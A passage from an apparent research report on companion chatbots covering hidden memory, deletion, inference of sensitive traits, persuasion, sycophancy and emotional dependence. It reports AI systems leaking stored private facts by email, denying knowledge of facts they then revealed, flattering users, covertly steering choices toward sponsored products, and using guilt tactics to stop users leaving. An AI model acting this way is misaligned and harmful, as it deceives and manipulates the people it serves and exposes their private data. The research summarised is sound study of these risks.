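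Jarin and colleagues summarize the gap as "around 20%", which is the difference between two columns of the table. Specific questions recovered 42% of the 83 facts on average and the memory page showed 21%, a gap of 21 percentage points. Their abstract could give the impression that users see only 20% of what a product stores, while elsewhere they write that visible memory reveals 20% less than the total.

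Across the five products, the page showed about 42% of the stored facts the researchers found. Claude's page showed about 81%, Replika's 65% and ChatGPT's 49%, while Copilot's and Gemini's showed none. However, when the invented users pasted in text that happened to contain phrases like "remember this", Copilot's page showed 40% of the facts, while Gemini's still showed none.

Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable substitute for a complete page. The table counts a fact if it came out even once in repeated tests, but a single specific question to ChatGPT produced the right fact only 35% of the time. Copilot said it didn't know one invented user's date of birth when the researchers asked directly, then revealed it in response to an indirect request. Indirect or pressuring requests also brought out some other facts that direct questions had missed, including health conditions and self-harm. If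 Denise asked Sam what it knew about her drinking and Sam answered "nothing", the operator's system might still have a record of it.

These tests show that the products could still produce facts that appeared neither in the current chat nor on the memory page, but they can't show where those facts were stored. Either a hidden profile or a search that could still reach recently deleted chats would explain the results. Only the companies can confirm which explanation is right, and the answer affects how long the information lasts.

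The products differed in both what they kept and how much. ChatGPT stored all of the invented users' financial details, all of their painful life events and 91% of their health facts. Claude stored the fewest facts overall but also kept every financial detail. No product showed a passport, phone or Social Security number on its memory page after ordinary chats.

All four general assistants stored more when pasted text included phrases like "remember this". The increase was 25 percentage points in Copilot, 16 in Claude, 11 in Gemini and 4 in ChatGPT. Replika stored less than before, about 47% of the facts. The increase is a problem because "remember" in a pasted email usually isn't addressed to the assistant. A woman who pastes in a message from her clinic and asks for help replying hasn't asked the assistant to keep a record of her surgery.

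Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored facts could leave the product. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send email on its own. When they deliberately provoked it, it put stored facts into emails to an outside recipient in 32% of attempts. These facts included a home address and an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, neither of which had come up in the conversation. The test shows that such leaks are possible, but it didn't measure how often they happen when nobody is trying to cause them.

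The tests used only two invented people on free accounts, and the products were changing. OpenAI was planning to extend its new memory system to free users in the same weeks, and Anthropic changed Claude's memory soon after the tests ended. The exact percentages are probably out of date already. The finding that the page users see can differ greatly from what the system stores is more likely to last, and OpenAI now acknowledges that its summary is partial.

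### After the user presses delete

Jarin and colleagues also deleted everything they could, both chats and saved memories, and waited 48 hours before asking again. Claude and Gemini revealed almost nothing after ordinary chats. ChatGPT still answered 27% of the specific questions correctly, compared with 35% before the saved memories were deleted. Copilot went from 25% to 24%. Replika still answered 13% correctly, and the information it retained included mental health, medical conditions and self-harm.

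Some of these answers might be guesses. A chatbot could easily guess correctly whether someone is in a relationship, but ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT still produced, is an unlikely guess. Full deletion also had inconsistent effects on Copilot, cutting its correct answers from 33% to 2% after chats with pasted text but making almost no difference after ordinary chats. Variation this large makes the figures a poor basis for ranking the products.

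The short wait limits what we can conclude from the test. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to propagate and that it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Facts that come back after two days may no longer do so after two months. But few users know about the delay, and the product gives them no reliable way to tell when it is over. Denise could delete a confession on Monday, see an empty page, and still get a reply on Wednesday that draws on it.

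### Facts that nobody typed

Systems can also infer things that users never said. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One commenter complained about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the person lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn. Models are much better now, and a companion AI usually has far more text to work with than a few comments.

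Personality is harder to infer than a home city. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) compared a GPT-4 chatbot's estimates of people's personality, based on chatting with them, with their results on a standard questionnaire. The average correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was about 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation toward revealing topics and about 0.22 when the conversation was more natural. Participants found both kinds of conversation equally pleasant, so they would have had little reason to notice that one was assessing them more closely.

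Dash and colleagues (2026) found that 14% of ChatGPT's notes were things the system had logically inferred. They also trained open models to imitate how ChatGPT writes notes, then applied them to messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. Between 32% and 35% of the resulting notes contained personal data, up from 28%, and psychological content also increased. So ChatGPT's saved notes contained only some of what a system could extract from the same conversations.

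An inference can also affect the user without being stored. If the prompt contains six months of Denise's late-night messages, the model can generate a reply suited to someone who is depressed without writing "depressed" anywhere. Even an accurate memory page could list the messages the system used but couldn't show her the inference, which existed only while the model was generating the reply.

Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users when a message reveals something sensitive and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis, which still hints that the user uses it. In a test on 36 messages, nearly all of the rewritten versions revealed less about the user, and the answers stayed similar. The tool may work well for people who want information, but it offers much less to people who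 want to confide. Denise, for example, wants Sam to respond to her own drinking, not to explain alcohol use in general.

### When the inference is wrong

An accurate system can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 100 of a hypothetical operator's 1,000 users are depressed, a system that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 80 users who are depressed and 90 who are not.

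- Of the 100 depressed users, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 900 who are not depressed, it wrongly flags 90.
- It flags 170 people in all, and 80 / 170 is about 47%.

More than half of the people the system flags as depressed are not depressed. It wrongly flags only a small share of healthy users, but there are nine times as many healthy users as depressed ones.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 30% of users were depressed, as might be true among people who confide in a chatbot late at night, about 77% of the flags would be correct. For a condition that affects only 1% of users, an equally accurate system would be correct in only about 7% of its flags. An operator that tests its detector on a group where half the people have the condition will see excellent results, but many of the flags on its actual users may be wrong.

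The harm from these errors depends on how the operator uses the flag. If it only makes Sam's tone gentler, the 90 healthy people lose little, and some might like it. If the operator keeps the flag as a risk score, uses it to decide what those people can talk about, or passes it to someone else, they suffer the consequences of being wrongly labelled depressed. The 20 depressed people the system missed may get no extra support, and they can't tell that it classified them as not depressed.

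Users can correct some of the errors they can see. The person who isn't a Nirvana fan can delete the note, and ChatGPT lets people edit their memory summary. A user can't correct a depression score that is hidden from her. She may notice that the conversations feel different but not know why, and what she says may not change the score. Even if she found out about it, correcting it could mean telling the operator more. For instance, to show that she was grieving and not depressed, she might have to explain who had died.

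Showing users everything could also expose it to other people who pick up their phones. A page that listed Denise's drinking, her debts and the system's guesses about her mood would be useful to her, but also to her husband if he opened the app before the custody hearing. Jarin and colleagues suggest asking for a password or PIN before showing the most sensitive memories. That would let an operator give Denise a fuller account without leaving it open to anyone who has her phone. It would also work for inferred attributes, if the operator was willing to list them.

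## Does personal knowledge make an AI better at influencing someone?

Suppose a lender pays Sam's operator for every new borrower. The system already has a record of Denise's $19,000 debt, the custody hearing and six months of late-night messages. It seems obvious that the system could sell her a loan more easily than a stranger could.

Personal knowledge might help the system influence Denise in several ways. The system could choose a better argument, such as how unpaid cards might look to a judge. It could choose its timing and bring up the loan at 11:40 on a bad night. It could draw on the trust that builds up when a companion remembers things, so that she accepts a suggestion she would question from anyone else. Or it could tell her what she wants to hear, perhaps that borrowing is a way of taking charge. Researchers have done a lot of work on arguments and a fair amount on flattery,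 but much less on trust and, it seems, almost none on timing.

### Choosing better arguments

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. Half the opponents received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

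The odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal facts about them than when it was a human without those facts. Compared with the same human opponents, the odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without the facts and 16% lower for humans with them, but either of those differences could be due to chance.

To learn whether the personal facts helped, we need to compare GPT-4 with and without them. The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference. But in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. With the error fixed, the facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. So the six facts might have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all, and Salvi and colleagues now say that this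 comparison can't settle whether they helped.

A much larger study found that personalization helps, but only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale.

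The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on past conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details. They trained a separate model to pick whichever of several possible replies was most likely to persuade that person. Overall, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

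Other changes increased persuasion more than knowing the user's opinions did. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so knowing the user's opinions added about as much as one or two extra claims. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

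The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Salvi and colleagues' corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. If the effect was larger in the debates, one reason may be that GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. That left little space for evidence, so choosing the right angle would matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had several turns to present many facts, and even without a profile they could learn what mattered to people from their replies. This explanation is a guess, since neither study tested it.

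Age and party affiliation are also very different from what Denise tells Sam. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the psychologists Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's demographics shouldn't help if the person doesn't care much about those traits, and that personality or moral values should work better. Some evidence supports this. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Matz and colleagues ran four studies with 1,788 people and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to them had more influence than generic ones. The outcomes included how persuasive people found the messages and what they were willing to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, since people can find a message convincing without changing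 their minds.

Yazan and colleagues' own experiment is a useful check because its 407 participants had no prior opinion on the issue. They read that experts wanted a fictional city to set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project, then talked to an assistant that argued against this. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them through the participant's job or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis. The plain version persuaded people most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them did no better than the plain version.

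In every version, though, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, so the assistant could sway people without knowing anything about them. The tailoring was clumsy, because the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background. A companion that mentioned the custody hearing in passing might be more persuasive.

Personal information can also backfire when it is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different sort of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. If a companion's notes about a user are unreliable, as some of ChatGPT's saved notes were, using them could make the companion less persuasive.

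### Memory and trust

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the situation of confiding in a companion AI. The Google DeepMind researchers asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a growing summary of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and the third's started fresh each day.

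People whose chatbot remembered them felt no closer to it than people whose chatbot didn't, and they did not report disclosing more. They were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a task that tested overreliance. Closeness grew in all three groups, which suggests that returning every day mattered more than being remembered.

Two exploratory results hint at an effect. People in the memory group accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in the same task, and the number of personal details they shared grew faster from day to day. They didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may have told the chatbot more without noticing. But the researchers didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons they made, so either could be due to chance.

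After the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels intrusive when it seems to know someone too soon. But the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on day one, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions for personalizing replies may explain the difference.

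The chatbot also wasn't set up to change anyone's mind. The researchers told it not to speculate about users beyond the information it had, and after a pilot they also told it not to intensify people's emotions. The findings therefore apply to memory in a fairly restrained adviser. An operator that tuned its companion to sell loans or keep people talking would use the same memory differently.

*MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system designed for persuasion. It records each persona's past sessions, current trust and receptiveness, and concessions, along with which strategies have worked. The system uses this record for each reply, much as ordinary products use saved notes. Such a record might show that Denise resists advice about money but agrees to more on nights when she can't sleep.

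A record of someone's good and bad nights would help a persuader choose when to make a suggestion. But nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a companion makes the same suggestion on both kinds of night. The closest study is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which tested companions that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

The evidence on trust is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which chatbots with access to past conversations seemed more like friends and less like tools. But *Sensed but Not Told* describes studies of conversations about charity in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who trusted the assistant more were more easily persuaded, but neither tailoring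 nor warmth worked by raising trust. None of these studies gave people months to build trust in one companion.

### Telling people what they want to hear

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters the user more than the situation justifies. If Denise complains, correctly, that her lawyer never answers emails, Sam should agree, but it would be sycophantic to agree that a bottle of wine a night can't matter at a custody hearing. Similarly, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only "inappropriate agreement", where the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said.

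The best evidence from real conversations comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for whatever they liked over two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

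The models answered with no context, with a student's chats, or with a memory profile extracted from those chats using a separate prompt. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| | No context | Real chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
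| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Having personal information about someone may not by itself make a model flatter them more. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. How accurately a model understood a student's personality had no detectable effect on agreement. Even unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini.

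Knowledge did matter when the models explained political issues. Their explanations matched students' views more closely only when the models had worked out those views correctly. The match was about a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when a model understood a student's views very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all. Someone reading such an explanation may think it is neutral, because she has no other version to compare it with.

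Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement and sent them to 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. So part of the effect seems to come from having any personal conversation in the prompt, even one about someone else.

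*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes 80,433 trials by Prasad in which sycophancy depended much more on whether earlier exchanges leaned toward agreement or correction than on the conversation's length. If Sam has agreed with Denise for six months, the transcript itself may make Sam's next reply more agreeable.

Memory can preserve a mistake after the conversation that produced it has ended. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases where an assistant accepts a user's claim, saves it to memory, and relies on it in a later chat without access to the original exchange. Suppose Denise tells Sam in March that she could stop drinking whenever she liked, and the system saves that as a fact. In September, the note would look as reliable as her job title. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and reports that such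 systems may increase sycophancy. In *PersistBench* (2026), models echoed stored beliefs, flattered the user's self-image and deferred to claims of expertise, even though the new question called for an objective answer.

Operators can make a model more sycophantic without intending to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated judges to grade its replies. Some of the grading rubrics emphasized values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that the researchers chose because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. Training with these rubrics produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with rubrics that played those values down. The effect is modest and was found in one small model, but the maker of a companion would want to reward these same values.

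In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was for agreement with correct claims. However, the margin was 23 points when users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, made unfounded claims about morality or relationships, which are subjects people often confide about.

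Sycophancy can change how people behave. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately toward others. If Sam tells Denise that her sister is being unreasonable, Denise may be less likely to call her. The reply would reinforce what Denise was already inclined to do, even if the operator had no opinion about her sister.

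### Selling things inside the conversation

Advertising gives an operator a clearer reason to influence users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

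The table shows the average detection score. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
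| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, and all five models did so about equally well. Only 22% of people in the main persuasion group and 15% in the covert group noticed any steering. Labeling the sponsored books and warning people beforehand reduced the effect by about 6 percentage points, a reduction that could be due to chance.

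The chatbots often undersold books that weren't sponsored by adding warnings or describing them flatly. These tactics were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, and personalized pitches also predicted it. The models decided when to use each tactic, so these patterns don't prove which tactics caused the sales. But they suggest why people have trouble noticing, since a user who reads a dull description of a good book can't tell why it is dull, whatever an operator promises in its advertising rules.

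Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created "genuine conviction", which seems too strong because most people in every group took the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about another 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

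*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found similar confusion when researchers put personalized ads in a chatbot's answers. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those who saw a version with a sponsored icon said they hadn't noticed the icon. One participant felt the chatbot was "just giving suggestions".

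People might check a loan recommendation more carefully than a book recommendation because more is at stake. But they might check it less carefully if it came from the only confidant who knew they were in debt. We can't tell which from the book experiment, because participants had just met the chatbot. The experiment does show that a commercial instruction to a chatbot can change many people's choices even when the system has no stored knowledge of them.

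### Months with the same companion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that personalized messages. Most research on AI persuasion also involves a single short encounter, such as rating one message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes for politics and 10 for charity. *Talk2AI* (2026) is an exception because participants returned each week to talk again, but they talked to a model the researchers had assigned, not a companion they had chosen and grown fond of.

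The missing experiment would spend months following people who are attached to a companion AI. The companion would use what they had confided to influence some of them but not others, and researchers would compare what the two groups did about money, health and relationships. An ethics board would have good reason to reject the study. A companion's operator could run a similar experiment on its own users, and outsiders might never learn the result.

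We can't simply scale up the short studies. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of that shift remains after a month, and the effects add up and fade at a steady rate. One conversation a month would then eventually produce a shift of about 17 points (10 / 0.6), and one a week about 49 points. These totals depend heavily on the assumptions, and nobody knows whether the tenth conversation works as well as the first.

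A companion may have more influence than a stranger in a political study, because its users come back voluntarily and often ask what to do. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Denise probably has firmer views on taxes than on whether to consolidate her credit cards, and she should be easier to influence where she is undecided. But a user who talks to the same companion every night has many chances to notice that it keeps mentioning loans, and she might start to discount everything it tells her about money.

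The persuasion experiments also don't test how well secrets help advertisers choose whom to approach and what to offer them, which may be the most valuable use of a secret. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people political issues, and Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, which made for fair comparisons. Denise's confession might do little to improve the wording of a loan offer, but the lender would still learn from it that she needs money, has told nobody else, and has a court date coming up.

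## Does confiding in a chatbot lead to emotional dependence?

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that its absence causes distress, or that it displaces other support. By autumn, Denise talks to Sam most nights, but that alone doesn't make her dependent. She would be dependent if a weekend outage of the app left her miserable, or if she had stopped ringing her sister because Sam is easier. If she shrugged off the outage and rang her sister, she would just have a habit she enjoys.

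Researchers usually measure parts of emotional dependence by asking people how sad they feel when a conversation ends, how much they want to bring their problems to the chatbot, and how much time they spend with other people. Many studies measure only loneliness or general well-being. But somebody could depend heavily on a chatbot and feel less lonely because of it, so a finding about loneliness alone doesn't show whether people are dependent.

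### Do lonely people seek chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford study of Character.AI users mentioned earlier, draws on a survey of 1,131 people and 4,664 donated chat sessions. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being than people with other reasons.

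Companionship users with an average level of disclosure scored 0.28 lower on well-being than other users. In the same model, this gap was wider among people who disclosed more (β = −0.38, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.14). At one standard deviation above average disclosure, the gap grows to 0.66 (0.28 + 0.38). At one standard deviation below, companionship users score about 0.10 higher than other users, which is close to no difference.

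This result depends on who counts as a companionship user. When the researchers instead counted the much larger group who described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner", the extra gap for heavy disclosers shrank to −0.11 and could be due to chance. In the survey data, more intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being.

Even the stronger version of the result is a correlation, and it has at least three possible explanations. Confiding in a companion AI might take the place of friends and make people unhappy. Unhappy people might confide more. Or something else might cause both, as when Denise's husband moved out, which made her miserable and gave her a reason to install the app. The donated chats make the second explanation plausible. Of the conversations with a lot of self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts,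 and people who write about such things were probably struggling before they opened the app.

Surveying the same people twice helps a little in testing whether confiding causes dependence, because a cause has to come before its effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who reported disclosing a lot to chatbots in the first survey were not significantly more likely to use chatbots intensively a year later, to use them for companionship, or to still be using them. The people who kept using chatbots were the ones who had used them intensively from the start. This counts against the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

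The same follow-up found no direct link between early use and later well-being. It did find small indirect links, in which early use predicted later use, and later use was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being. But the second survey measured later use, time with other people and later well-being at the same time, so we still can't tell which came first.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly reduce their sense of connection. In the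 Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the idea that lonely people turn to AI "very intuitive" and finds it more surprising that turning to AI might make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

### Trials that assign the conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial of 981 people, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. To avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to confide, the trial randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A March 2025 draft reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to ease loneliness. The revised version reports no significant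 effects of any of these assignments on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

In the trial, people assigned to talk about personal matters did not become detectably more dependent than people assigned to talk about something else. But everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one. The researchers also didn't assign how much people chatted. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) notes that in longitudinal experimental work, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is another correlation, and lonely participants may chat for longer because they are lonely.

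Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found effects on attachment. They built five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model could use their earlier chats.

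People who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended than people who used a relationship-avoiding one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Discussing personal matters raised people's reliance on the chatbot by about 9 points compared with discussing politics, and this gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This is the best experimental evidence that confiding increases reliance, but the measure of reliance includes wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. People who discuss politics have less advice to act on, so part of the gap may reflect the topic rather than greater dependence.

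Kirk and colleagues also examined whether people keep wanting a chatbot after they start to like it less. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People's sadness at parting rose, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 11 people who have personal conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot, one extra person develops this pattern. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

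Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version of the model, at around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unadjusted model and 1 is the most effusive. People liked the most effusive version less. The typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on this scale. Memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference, as in the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues.

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. They did no worse than a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to these two groups. Confiding doesn't seem to have helped or actively hurt people.

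Fortune (2026) describes a much larger trial, from the economic research network CESifo, that suggests harm. Of 12,365 French adults, half held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest went about their normal lives, and the chatbot group ended up lonelier. A sample this large can detect very small differences, so this finding alone doesn't show how much lonelier a person would feel. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships over 21 days compared with a control group. However, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more.

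In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's, and they saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant change in mood or broader well-being.

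The participants rarely confided in AI, as only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked family for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Chatbots can apparently replace contact with other people just by answering ordinary questions, so some of the loneliness among people who confide in them may have nothing to do with confiding. The trial also excluded anyone too attached to AI to give it up for $40 a week.

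The trials give some evidence that reliance increases and mixed evidence that loneliness increases slightly. They measured averages over a few weeks, mostly in ordinary adults. The average change can be near zero even if a few people become badly dependent, and none of the trials followed people who talked to a chatbot every night for a year.

### Relief from loneliness

Some experiments show benefits. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos did. People underestimated how much the companion would help. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

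Over time, texting a stranger may still help more than texting a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion did. The paper notes that the human pairs had first met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. It also describes a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' well-being compared with students who didn't get the app.

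The longest-lasting benefit was in a study of Replika reported by PsyPost. One group followed a plan that included regularly telling Replika how they felt and having deep conversations with it. A control group had counseling services and health education instead. The two groups were about equally lonely at the start, but the Replika group was less lonely one, three and five months later. This study is more relevant than most because the Replika group confided in the chatbot. But the plan also included psychological assessments and other activities, which could have helped.

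These studies conflict much less if we separate short-term relief from change over months. A conversation with Sam can make Denise feel less lonely at midnight but leave her just as lonely the next evening. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that people felt better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but that this improvement shrank over the weeks.

Relief is worth having even if it lasts only one night. When Denise opens the app at 11:40, she would usually otherwise lie awake, not talk to her sister. It becomes a problem if she also starts turning to Sam at six in the evening, when she would otherwise have talked to her sister.

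### What companions reply when users say goodbye

In the trials, the researchers decided how the chatbot behaved. A commercial operator may earn more when users stay longer, and an obvious time to try to keep them is at the end of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues tested how six apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges, and classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

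| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37% rises from 31% because it excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at a reward for staying and implying that the character would suffer.

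The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read one of these replies, or a flatter neutral one, and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

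| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
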